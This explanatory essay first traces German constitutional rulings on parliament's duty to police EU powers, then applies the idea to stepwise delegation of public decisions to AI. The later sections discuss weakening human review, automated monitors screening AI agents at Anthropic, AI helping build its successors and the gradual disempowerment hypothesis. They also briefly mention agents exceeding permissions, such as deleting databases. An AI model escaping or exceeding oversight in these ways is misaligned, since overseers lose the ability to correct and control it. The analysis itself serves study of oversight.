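This duty began with the 2009 judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, in which the Federal Constitutional Court called the responsibility for integration permanent. The court explained in paragraph 238 that approval at fixed points would not be enough, because EU institutions may go beyond the programme that parliament approved if they alone decide what the treaties mean and nobody outside can check them even in exceptional cases.

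Paragraph 240 therefore provides for two kinds of review in Germany. In an ultra vires review, the court examines whether an EU act exceeds the powers conferred on the Union. In an identity review, it examines whether an act violates the unchangeable core of the Basic Law, including human dignity and democracy, which Germany may not give up by treaty. Only the Federal Constitutional Court may make either finding, so that local courts cannot set aside EU regulations on these grounds.

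The Federal Constitutional Court did not explain in 2009 what parliament should do from day to day, but it said more in a 2016 case about the European Central Bank (ECB). According to the *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 21 June 2016* (2016) and the reasons that follow them, the German institutions can fulfil their responsibility only if they continuously monitor how the Union carries out the agreed programme. This monitoring is even more important for bodies with little democratic legitimacy of their own. The ECB is an example, since the treaties make it independent and no minister votes on its decisions.

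The permanent duty to monitor covers everything the Union does, not just a list of treaty articles. But it lacks the main strength of the Responsibility for Integration Act, under which parliament's inaction usually blocks a step. If the Bundestag neglects this duty, the EU act remains in force.

### The threshold for court review

An employment dispute gave the court its first occasion to say when it would find an EU act ultra vires. A car parts supplier in Schleswig-Holstein had hired 56 unemployed people on fixed-term contracts to handle peaks in demand. Thirteen of them were at least 52 years old, and German law had recently begun to let employers give people of that age fixed-term contracts without stating a reason.

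In 2005 the EU's Court of Justice held in another case, *Mangold*, that the German rule discriminated on grounds of age. It relied partly on a general principle that only two of the 15 member states had written into their constitutions, and partly on a directive that Germany did not yet have to implement. One of the supplier's employees then won his case in the German labour courts. The company complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the EU judges had exceeded their powers.

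The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in a decision known as *Honeywell*. Its *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 6 July 2010* (2010) allow an ultra vires finding only if the EU institution manifestly exceeded its powers and the excess causes a structurally significant shift of powers away from the member states. The Court of Justice must also have had an opportunity to rule on the question first. The German court allows the Court of Justice a "margin of error" and will accept an interpretation it considers wrong if the effect on the division of powers is small.

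The judges did not decide whether the reasoning in *Mangold* was defensible. They said that even if it was not, the ruling had created no new EU competence. The Council, including its German member, had already adopted the ban on age discrimination in the directive.

Pechstein wrote in *Zur Honeywell-Entscheidung des BVerfG vom 6.7.2010* that the decision eased relations with the Court of Justice but also raised the worry that the German court had reduced its review to a rhetorical façade. The case note *German Federal Constitutional Court* (2011) recalls that many observers had already wondered after the Lisbon judgment whether the court's actions would again be milder than its warnings.

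Justice Herbert Landau dissented. In his view, the 2009 judgment had required only a manifest excess, and the majority had added the second condition without good reason. He argued that if EU acts are legitimate only within the powers that parliament transferred, any act outside those powers lacks legitimacy, however little power it shifts. His logic seems right. The majority mainly wanted to keep EU law workable, which would be hard if every legal error by the Court of Justice led to a dispute with a national court.

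### Approving aid to other countries case by case

From 2010, during the euro crisis, Germany lent money to Greece and guaranteed loans to other euro states, in amounts that could strain its own budget. These rescue measures were largely agreements between governments, outside the EU budget, so the Bundestag could have approved a fund once and left the government to decide how to use it.

The court had already held in paragraph 256 of the Lisbon judgment that parliament must keep overall responsibility for public revenue and spending, because voters use elections to influence these decisions. On 7 September 2011 it applied this principle to the first rescue measures. It held that the Bundestag must individually approve every large aid measure that affects German spending and keep sufficient influence over how the money is used.

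The court did not stop the aid, and it left the legislature wide discretion over how much risk Germany could bear. The German law on the euro rescue fund only required the government to try to reach agreement with the Bundestag's budget committee before giving guarantees, but the court read this as requiring the committee's prior consent.

Three later rulings dealt with ways in which parliament could still lose control:

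- In February 2012 the court largely rejected a plan to let a committee of nine deputies take urgent or confidential decisions about the fund. All other deputies would have lost their say. The court allowed the arrangement only for certain bond purchases that had to remain secret.
- In September 2012 it let Germany join the permanent European Stability Mechanism only if Germany's liability could not rise above about €190 billion without its consent, and if secrecy rules did not prevent the Bundestag from receiving information.
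- In March 2014 it confirmed that Germany could take part, but required parliament to budget for possible payments. If Germany paid late, it could lose its voting rights in the fund, and the Bundestag would lose its influence with them.

These rulings partly fill a gap in the Responsibility for Integration Act because they base parliament's duty on how much Germany may have to pay, whichever treaty article is involved. A government therefore cannot avoid a vote on a large guarantee by giving it a different legal form. The rule works well because money is easy to measure and add up. A deputy can compare €190 billion with the federal budget, but no similar figure exists for the loss of influence over labour law or health care.

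The judges were concerned about Germany paying for decisions that others make, so the rule probably does not cover measures like the SAFE defence loans, which needed no new German commitment.

### What parliament must do about an excess of power

The ECB caused a different difficulty, because no government had to vote for its measures. On 6 September 2012 its Governing Council announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), a plan to buy unlimited amounts of bonds issued by euro states in a rescue programme. The ECB wanted its interest-rate policy to work in every euro country. The complainants thought it was making economic policy, which the treaties leave to the states, and financing governments, which the treaties forbid.

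The ECB had bought nothing under the plan when the German court decided the case in 2016. The announcement alone had greatly affected the financial markets, which was part of its purpose. A parliament that waited for the first purchase before objecting would have failed to respond to the plan's main effect.

The German judges put the question to the Court of Justice in January 2014, and that court upheld the plan in June 2015. The German judges accepted the ruling with visible reluctance and allowed the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, to take part on conditions drawn from it. For example, the ECB had to limit the volume of purchases from the outset and could hold bonds to maturity only in exceptional cases.

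The Federal Constitutional Court also defined the two halves of the *Honeywell* test more exactly. An excess is manifest if no legal argument can justify the power used. The Court of Justice loses its margin of error only when its interpretation is "manifestly utterly incomprehensible and thus objectively arbitrary". But the judges added that an excess can be manifest even if it results from careful reasoning and some academics see nothing wrong with it. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of "manifest", because if serious lawyers defend an interpretation with care, there is at least some legal argument for it.

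When the Union exceeds its powers, the excess is structurally significant if it could change the basic division of powers. The court assumes this where the Union would have needed a treaty amendment or one of the clauses that allow later changes. In Germany, the legislature would then have had to act under either Article 23(1) of the Basic Law or the Responsibility for Integration Act. The court therefore intervenes when the Union clearly does through practice what it could lawfully have done only after a German parliamentary decision.

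If an act crosses both thresholds, German authorities may not help prepare it or carry it out. The Bundestag and the government must also oppose it, but the court gives them considerable freedom in how they do so. The government can sue before the Court of Justice, and deputies can question ministers, debate the matter or pass a resolution. None of these steps removes the EU act by itself, so the duty requires effort rather than a particular result.

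### How a citizen enforces the duty

Citizens cannot bring a constitutional complaint against the ECB in the German court, because such complaints are only possible against German public authority. But they can complain that their own parliament and government did nothing. The court derives this claim from the right to vote in Article 38 of the Basic Law, which citizens had already relied on against the Treaty of Lisbon. It extends the claim to powers that the Union takes without a transfer.

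Any eligible voter can demand that the Bundestag and the government form a reliable opinion on whether the Union has exceeded its powers and what they can do about it. To be heard, complainants must explain in detail why the Union may have exceeded its powers in a manifest and structurally significant way. They must also show that they cannot get help from the ordinary courts or through a ruling by the Court of Justice. The Federal Constitutional Court can then send questions to the Court of Justice, and it takes the answers into account when it judges the inaction of the Bundestag and the government.

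The court says that the right protects only the core of democracy and does not let voters contest every parliamentary decision they think unlawful. In practice, access to the court is fairly broad. A citizen and 11,692 other people brought one of the complaints about OMT, and the parliamentary group of Die Linke brought a separate case. Schiek observes in *German Federal Constitutional Court's Ruling on Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT)* that someone has challenged each further step of integration before the court since the Treaty of Maastricht.

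In the OMT case, the Bundestag defended its own inaction. One of its lawyers, Christoph Möllers, had criticised the Lisbon judgment for forcing duties on parliament.

The same right also protects the formal requirements for transferring powers. In February 2020 the court annulled the German law approving a European patent court, after one lawyer complained. The roughly 35 deputies present for the final vote had all voted in favour, but the law needed the votes of two thirds of all Bundestag members. Parliament passed it again later that year with the required majority. The requirement was easy to enforce because the judges could count the votes and parliament could correct the mistake by voting again. Enforcement is much harder when citizens complain that parliament should have objected to something.

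### The judgment of 5 May 2020

On 5 May 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court declared acts of EU institutions ultra vires for the first time. The case concerned the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which the ECB and the national central banks had bought government bonds since 2015 to raise inflation. By late 2019 they held more than €2 trillion of these bonds. The Court of Justice had upheld the programme in December 2018.

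The German judges objected that the ECB had not weighed the monetary aim of its bond purchases against their economic effects. They did not rule out purchases on this scale. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020) mention effects on public debt, savings, pensions, house prices and the survival of unprofitable companies. If the ECB may ignore such effects, it can pursue almost any economic policy as long as it calls the purpose monetary.

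The Court of Justice had in effect left this assessment to the ECB. The German judges found this approach incomprehensible and therefore arbitrary, so they held that the Court's ruling did not bind them. They were especially worried about the combination of a central bank with broad discretion and a court that reviews it only lightly, which they wrote "paves the way for a continual erosion of Member State competences".

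The complainants won only in part. The judges found no clear evasion of the ban on financing governments, mainly because the central banks could buy no more than 33% of a bond issue and spread their purchases across countries according to a fixed key. The judges also warned against later changing the rules on sharing losses, since this could make Germany liable for other people's decisions.

The German government and the Bundestag had violated voters' rights by not objecting when the ECB omitted the assessment. They now had to press the ECB to carry it out. If the ECB did not provide a convincing assessment within three months, the Bundesbank had to stop taking part in the programme.

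It is debatable whether the excess was manifest. The judgment was heavily criticized, though some defended it, including the political scientist Martin Höpner in *Karlsruhe verdient Anerkennung* (2020), "Karlsruhe deserves recognition". The demand for reasons was sensible, because an independent central bank should be able to explain the side effects of buying so many bonds. But when the Constitutional Court called the Court of Justice's considered judgment arbitrary for reviewing the ECB too leniently, it moved some way from the margin of error it had promised in *Honeywell*.

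### What the judgment produced

In *Successful constitutional complaint against the public sector purchase program (PSPP)*, the campaign group Bündnis Bürgerwille expected the ECB to struggle. It argued that the ECB could no longer decide for itself whether its reasons were good enough, because the Bundestag and the government now had to find them convincing.

The Bundestag quickly accepted the ECB's justification for its bond purchases. In June 2020 the ECB's Governing Council discussed the purchases' benefits and side effects, and the Bundesbank gave the government and the Bundestag documents on this, some of them confidential. On 2 July the Bundestag adopted a motion by the governing parties together with the Free Democrats and the Greens. The motion stated that the ECB had made an adequate assessment and that the court's requirements had been met, and the Bundesbank continued to buy bonds.

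Some of the complainants thought this was too little and asked the court to enforce its judgment. The judges refused in April 2021 because the ECB's new assessment was not part of the original case and the government and the Bundestag had already acted. The duty had led to a document, some scrutiny and a vote within two months, but no change in the purchases. It did make the Bundestag take a public position on the ECB's reasoning, which it had not had to do in the previous five years.

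In June 2021 the European Commission opened proceedings against Germany for breaching EU law, because a national court had refused to follow the Court of Justice. The Commission closed the proceedings in December, after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law and the authority of the Court of Justice. The government also declared that only the Court of Justice could review the legality of EU acts, and promised to use all means at its disposal to avoid another ultra vires finding.

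This settlement was convenient but fragile, because a government cannot promise how independent judges will decide, and the German court has never accepted that the Court of Justice alone may decide whether the EU has exceeded its powers. The promise can still fit the government's constitutional duty if the government objects early enough to prevent such an excess, but not if it merely tries to keep these cases away from the German court.

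### The danger to uniform EU law

The Commission was mainly concerned about uniformity. EU law is supposed to apply equally in every member state, and the Court of Justice interprets it. If 27 national courts could each decide which EU acts were valid, a bank or an employer might face different European rules in different countries, and governments could ignore rulings they disliked.

In *Honeywell* the Federal Constitutional Court accepted that this danger was real but pointed to an opposite one. If national courts gave up all review, EU institutions would have the last word on the treaties even when their interpretation amounted to an amendment, and the states would no longer be masters of the treaties. The court therefore keeps the review but uses it rarely. Only one German court may make the finding, it must involve the Court of Justice first, and it tolerates ordinary errors.

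In 2016 the judges added that most other constitutional and supreme courts in the Union also set some limit to the primacy of EU law, citing decisions from Denmark, France, Italy, Poland, Spain and the Czech Republic, among others. This shows that the German position is not unusual, but it does little to answer the objection, because the danger to uniformity grows with every court that claims the same power.

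The German court's self-restraint also doesn't bind courts in other member states. Poland's prime minister welcomed the 2020 judgment, and in October 2021 the Polish Constitutional Tribunal, whose independence was in serious doubt, declared parts of the EU treaties incompatible with the Polish constitution. The German judges had ordered a better explanation of a bond programme, while the Polish tribunal was protecting a government's control over the courts. If the EU lets national judges decide when to disobey EU law, it will find it hard to accept the German ruling and reject the Polish one.

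Since 2020 the German court has been more cautious. On 6 December 2022 it rejected complaints about the €750 billion recovery fund. It had doubts about the legal basis but could not find that the EU had manifestly exceeded its powers, partly because the borrowing was limited in amount, duration and purpose. It also expected the government and the Bundestag to keep monitoring the risks to the German budget. Justice Peter Müller dissented because he thought the court should have referred the question to the Court of Justice.

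In September 2025 the court again avoided a conflict with the Court of Justice, in a dispute about whether a Protestant welfare organisation could require job applicants to belong to a church. It ruled for the employer, but stayed within the Court of Justice's interpretation of EU law and did not declare it ultra vires.

### A series of small excesses

Landau's second objection in 2010 matters more for competence creep. He wrote that the danger comes less often from one large seizure of power than from gradual developments, in which minor breaches "can have significant cumulative effects". A test that requires a significant shift may therefore miss the most dangerous kind of expansion.

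Suppose the Union, which may not organise national health services, adopts four laws over ten years. The first introduces a common format for hospital records, so that patients can be treated abroad. The second makes hospitals publish their waiting times in that format. The third sets minimum staffing for wards that admit patients from other member states. The Court of Justice upholds this third law because it helps people use services across borders. The fourth extends the staffing rule to all wards.

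The first two laws have a plausible connection with the internal market, so any excess is not manifest. The third is more doubtful, but the Court of Justice has accepted an argument for it. With the fourth, the Union now decides how many nurses a hospital in Bavaria must employ, a power that parliament never transferred to it. That law looks minor because most hospitals already have to staff some of their wards this way.

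The fourth law changes little compared with the third, but it is a large shift from the treaty that parliament approved. The 2016 definition of structural significance supports comparing the law with the treaty, because the test is whether the Union would have needed a treaty amendment or another formal step to exercise such a power. The definition does not require the court to treat earlier excesses as part of the original transfer.

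The 2020 judgment supports the same conclusion. The judges worried about what a lenient standard of review would allow over time, as well as what the ECB had already done. They also examined the original PSPP decision together with four later amendments. But all five belonged to one programme and had the same defect, so examining them together only weakly supports assessing the combined effect of separate laws on different subjects.

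There is no obvious procedural obstacle either. Citizens complain about their own parliament's inaction, and parliament can fail to react to a series of acts as well as to a single act. The German court could ask the Court of Justice about the latest act and describe the earlier ones as background.

The requirement that the excess be manifest is a much greater obstacle. Defensible laws do not become indefensible just because there are four of them, and each sets a precedent that makes the next easier to defend. Landau tried to deal with this in *Mangold* by objecting to the way the Court of Justice had combined several doctrines. Lawyers had long accepted each doctrine separately, but the result followed only from the combination. The majority examined these elements separately and found none of them serious enough.

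Under present case law, the court could probably add up small excesses when assessing their significance, provided that at least one of them is manifest. It would have difficulty stopping a series in which every step is arguable. Paragraph 264 of the Lisbon judgment does cover the Union's powers as a whole. If they outgrow the Union's democratic legitimacy, Germany must work for change and, in extreme circumstances, refuse to take part any further. But this remedy is for a Union that has come to resemble a federal state, and it would not help against a staffing rule for hospitals.

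Unlike the court, the Bundestag can act before the Union has manifestly exceeded its powers. It can criticise a proposal, ask the government to vote against it or demand a treaty amendment. The judges have not said how often the Bundestag must review the Union's powers as a whole, or which earlier date it should use for comparison.

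## How authority passes to AI systems in small steps

Public authorities can hand decisions to AI systems a little at a time, much as states have let EU powers grow. In this stepwise delegation, each change is too minor to prompt a review. An agency might start with a program that sorts applications by urgency. A year later the program also recommends a decision on each one. Then officials approve the recommendations in batches, and eventually they open a file only if the applicant complains. The law that set up the agency may stay the same throughout.

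The agency remains legally responsible for every decision, so in a formal sense no authority has moved. But fewer and fewer decisions pass before someone who could say no. This can happen in three ways, each of which resembles something from the EU:

- Officials widen a system's mandate, for instance by letting it decide cases that it previously only prepared. This is like using a passerelle clause.
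- Human review weakens in practice, though no one decides that it should. This is like competence creep.
- A system widens its own scope or helps build its successor. This comes closest to *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*.

### Officials widen a system's mandate

A passerelle decision removes a government's veto over laws in a field that the Union already governs. An agency similarly removes an official's veto when it lets software decide cases that the software used to prepare. In both cases someone makes the decision on a particular day, so a law could require parliament's approval first.

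Australia's Robodebt scheme grew through decisions of this kind. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Minister for Social Services proposed it as a budget measure in 2015. It began that year as a pilot, and later budgets expanded it.

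The scheme relied heavily on income averaging. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* explains that automated systems averaged a person's yearly income and applied the result to their fortnightly benefit payments. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging spreads her income over 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight she claimed for. She earned nothing in those fortnights and was entitled to the benefits, but the calculation shows a debt.

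Government lawyers had seen the problem before the pilot began. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in an Australian legal magazine, traces the plan to a departmental minute of June 2014, which did not identify legislation as an obstacle. In November the Department of Social Services, a separate department, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation". Cameron Brown, a former director at Social Services, told the Commission that the advice was as definitive as any he had seen and that the proposal had to change substantially. But according to SBS, a lawyer from Social Services said the department had not passed the advice on to the Department of Human Services.

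If averaging broke the existing law, the government needed a different scheme or a new statute, but it went ahead without either. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The government kept the scheme going until November 2019, when it announced that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaging.

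Commissioner Catherine Holmes delivered her report on Robodebt in July 2023. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, she called it remarkable "how little interest there seems to have been in ensuring the Scheme's legality". She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the lack of a legal basis. The foreword to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* quotes the verdict that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

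Robodebt was not technically an AI system, as a lawyer quoted by IDM points out. It applied a simple, incorrect calculation. The example is still relevant because officials widen a mandate in the same way whatever the software does. A bigger problem is that Robodebt is only partly an example of small steps, since the first step already broke the law and a lawyer had advised in time that it did. A duty to ask parliament before each expansion would have helped only if someone had told parliament about that advice.

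Still, such a duty would have made ministers state the scheme's legal basis in public several times as it grew. The budgets did not make them do this. In a budget vote, deputies decide whether to pay for a measure, and they will normally assume that it is lawful.

The Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, which would need legislation. But Hamilton points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission*, a note for Australia's parliament, that the executive can carry out most of the 57 recommendations through administrative action. Much of the repair is therefore left to the branch of government that had widened the scheme.

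A passerelle clause is much harder to use and to undo than a delegation to an AI system, so the comparison between them fails. Every government must agree to use the clause, while the head of an agency can often widen a system's mandate alone. She can also narrow it again the following week, whereas Germany needs the other member states' agreement to regain a veto it has given up. Being able to narrow the mandate is an advantage only as long as the agency still employs people who can do the system's work.

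### Review weakens although nobody decides that it should

Many agencies promise that a person will have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses one such promise, for a tool called Avola that recommends benefits decisions to caseworkers. According to its entry in a public register of algorithms, Avola decides nothing automatically. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and if they disagree with Avola they have to write a justification, which quality assurance staff then check.

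The participant described a risk but had not measured how often caseworkers give in. Experiments give better evidence of this, because researchers can plant errors and count how many people find them.

#### What reviewers catch

In October 2026, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people write short Python programs with an AI coding agent (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). Each person completed six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement in the task description. Participants had been told beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions.

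The participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on the ones where they fixed the defect. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

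These numbers show that review can be poor from the start, but not that it gets worse. The participants improved from catching 10 of 36 defects in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions had performed. However, they caught half the hidden defects in tasks that came right after one where the agent had visibly failed, and only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This could mean that a single success makes people much less careful, but 11 tasks by six participants are far too few to establish that.

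In interviews before the experiment, one regular user of AI tools described the same tendency: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The user was explaining a choice, since checking everything takes a lot of effort and a tool that has worked 50 times will probably work again.

Extra work can also discourage people from correcting errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Participants who had to supply the correct figure whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Bonus payments for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so the quality of a review depends partly on who does it.

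Avola's caseworkers face a similar arrangement if they can accept a recommendation without effort but must write a report to reject it. This requirement sensibly discourages officials from refusing benefits on a whim, but it also gives a tired caseworker a reason to accept a recommendation she suspects is wrong.

#### Evidence that people resist automated advice

Other experiments have found people willing to ignore a machine's advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the American public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes a trial in which judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. It also describes other studies that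 found frequent overrides.

So people do not approve everything unchecked. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* tested only whether people follow bad advice. It left out errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem that the system has failed to flag, and these are mostly the errors that an official checking finished decisions has to avoid. Judges are also unusually well placed to resist bad advice, because they are used to giving their own reasons and nobody expects them to agree with a score.

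The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the tendency to over-rely on automated outputs seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. This fits the results above. Review is likely to be weak where errors are not apparent and agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing, and an agency with a large backlog could easily create both conditions unintentionally.

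#### Does review decline over time?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents weaken human oversight. Users who have to approve one action after another stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Over time they also lose the skills they need to judge the work, because the system does the tasks they used to practise on. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which better machines leave their operators less prepared for failures.

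The argument is plausible, and Mitchell and colleagues cite considerable research on skill loss. But theirs is a position paper, and the experiments described here mostly test people over short periods. The evidence that reviewers miss errors is much stronger than the evidence that the same reviewers miss more of them after five years.

Actual use provides some evidence of change over time. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users give it more freedom. Part of this is probably justified trust, and the tool has also improved. But each user changes a setting for private reasons, and nobody decides how much supervision there is overall.

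#### Where the comparison with competence creep fails

In both competence creep and weakening review, practice moves away from the governing text while the text stays the same. Competence creep usually leaves documents behind, such as directives and judgments. Weakening review is harder to trace, because an official clicks the same button whether they looked at the file for ten seconds or ten minutes. The applicant can appeal against the decision but has hardly any way to show that nobody read the file.

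An agency can, however, measure the decline by adding files with known errors to the pile and counting how many come back corrected, as Dissanayake and colleagues did with code. No comparable test measures how far the Union has moved from the treaty that parliaments approved.

### Systems that widen their own scope or help build their successors

*Kompetenz-Kompetenz* is a legal power, and no AI system has it. An agent that deletes a database without permission exceeds its powers rather than enlarging them, so ultra vires is the better comparison. Such cases do occur. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its systems, and disclosed six cases.

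A system comes closer to *Kompetenz-Kompetenz* when its permitted scope depends on its own output. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI in public services, notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. The study covered one task and one model and did not test how well reviewers work, but the point holds generally. Suppose an agency's system sends officials only the cases about which it is less than 95% certain. If an update makes the system more confident, officials will see fewer cases, even though no one at the agency has changed the threshold. They also won't see cases where the system is at least 95% certain but wrong.

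#### Claude's share of the work on its successors

AI systems also help build the next generation of AI systems. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published figures on this in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. A Reuters report in The Business Times puts the share at 1% in March, which is consistent with Mint's figures.

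Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works fully autonomously. AI "leads" at level 4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5.

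The figures may be unreliable because Anthropic rated itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. It also has mixed incentives, since a high number impresses investors but alarms regulators. Even if the exact share is wrong, a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the method.

An outside check exists, but it is also limited. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked with Anthropic from August to late October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI used in the company's own research, but called that share very uncertain. Staff used the models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that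 autonomous contributions might soon matter more. Citing confidentiality, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so METR warned that the public would have to trust its judgement more than usual.

#### What human supervision means at this scale

In August, according to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any given moment on the busiest of Anthropic's internal platforms. An automatic monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A separate system checks the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 a week reach a person.

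The researchers who give the agents their tasks also supervise them, so these 50 transcripts are not the only human check. But machines do most of the routine screening of other machines. The low share of blocked actions is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad actions.

#### Who still decides

Claude cannot decide what its successor may do. A system at level 5 could identify a problem, determine what work it required, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement, but Anthropic says that none of the measured work is at that level. Claude's position is therefore closer to that of the European Commission, which drafts most EU laws but cannot adopt them. Drafting gives the Commission a lot of influence, but not the competence to decide on its own competences.

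More worryingly, the comparison also fails because a minister can read the Commission's draft before voting on it, but the people who approve a new AI model cannot tell what it will do in every situation, even after testing it. If earlier models did much of the work of building and testing the new one, people may understand it less well than they understood its predecessor.

This matters to a legislature mainly through procurement. Suppose a ministry carefully tests a model before using it on benefits claims, under a contract that lets the supplier install updates. Three years later, a system the ministry never examined is recommending decisions, and an earlier version may have helped to build it. The ministry decided only once, at the start, and that decision covers every later version. The German court refused to let parliament approve later treaty steps in advance like this.

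### A benefits agency over six years

An invented case shows how these changes can combine. An agency makes 1,000,000 decisions a year on housing benefit. Software recommends each decision, and an official reviews it. A statute requires the agency to get parliament's approval for any step that takes 20% or more of its decisions out of individual human review. Each year the agency moves another 150,000 decisions out of review.

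| Year | Moved out of review | As a share of all decisions | As a share of decisions still under review | Total without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,000 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 150,000 | 15% | 18% | 30% |
| 3 | 150,000 | 15% | 21% | 45% |
| 4 | 150,000 | 15% | 27% | 60% |
| 5 | 150,000 | 15% | 38% | 75% |
| 6 | 150,000 | 15% | 60% | 90% |

No single step reaches 20%, so the agency never has to ask for approval. After six years, officials review one decision in ten. In the sixth year the agency abolishes 60% of the remaining review, but the statute counts this as a 15% step, the same as in the first year.

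An agency can expand the software's authority step by step without anyone trying to evade the statute. The first batch might consist of renewals in which nothing has changed since last year and officials almost never corrected the software. The second batch differs slightly from the first, and by then the agency can point to a year without serious complaints. In the fourth year the agency has a backlog, and because officials had less to do, it has not replaced some of those who retired.

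Now suppose that 2% of the software's recommendations are wrong, spread evenly over all cases, and that officials catch half of the errors in the cases they review. At the start, the software makes 20,000 errors a year, and 10,000 reach applicants. After six years, 18,000 errors a year reach applicants because nobody reviews those cases. Officials catch half of the remaining 2,000, so 19,000 errors reach applicants in total. The real number would be lower if the agency ended review for the easiest cases first, as it should.

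But review could also have weakened before the agency moved any cases. If officials began to catch only a quarter of the errors, 15,000 wrong decisions would reach applicants each year instead of 10,000. Those 5,000 extra wrong decisions are more than half the number that the six later steps would add. The agency could still truthfully report that officials reviewed every decision.

The weaker review would also make the later steps easier to justify. Because officials no longer check properly, they would correct 5,000 recommendations a year instead of 10,000. A manager can easily conclude, wrongly, that the software has become twice as good and that reviewers spend most of their time confirming correct recommendations. That conclusion is the best argument for taking the next 150,000 decisions out of review.

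### The gradual disempowerment argument

Some researchers think a similar process could affect whole societies. Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans could lose influence over their institutions through many small handovers to AI, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025).

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and cooperation, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. AI would also make the systems more effective at following any harmful incentives they already contain. Because economic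 power can buy political influence, a loss in one area speeds up losses in the others, until people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could be permanent and might even end in human extinction.

They argue that states depend on people to pay taxes, serve in the security forces and work as officials. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive, whereas governments that live on oil revenue have often been less responsive to their people. Soldiers can refuse an order to shoot, and officials can use discretion when a rule would produce an absurd result. The benefits agency also loses some of this restraint. In the first year, a government that wanted to apply a harsh new rule would have needed thousands of officials to go along with it, but by the seventh year it would need far fewer.

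Kulveit and colleagues expect that democratic procedures could continue but mean less and less, because politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. This goes further than the German court's concern. It also suggests a limit to the German solution, since a parliament could dutifully approve every later step on the advice of the systems whose powers it was extending.

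Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument leaves out society's reactions. He welcomes its attention to politics and culture but thinks the scenario still treats technology as driving everything else. He objects that its feedback loops only make things worse and that people slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In his view, people respond to what they expect from AI, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can cause it to fail. They form movements, countries take different paths, and a trend that looked steady can stop or reverse. He thinks that anticipating very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden social break, which he calls a social singularity.

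The charge is a little unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. This explains why resistance would be difficult, but Jedlička is right that difficult resistance sometimes succeeds. The argument also depends on AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, and on competition that puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage, whereas an agency that pays housing benefit has no competitors.

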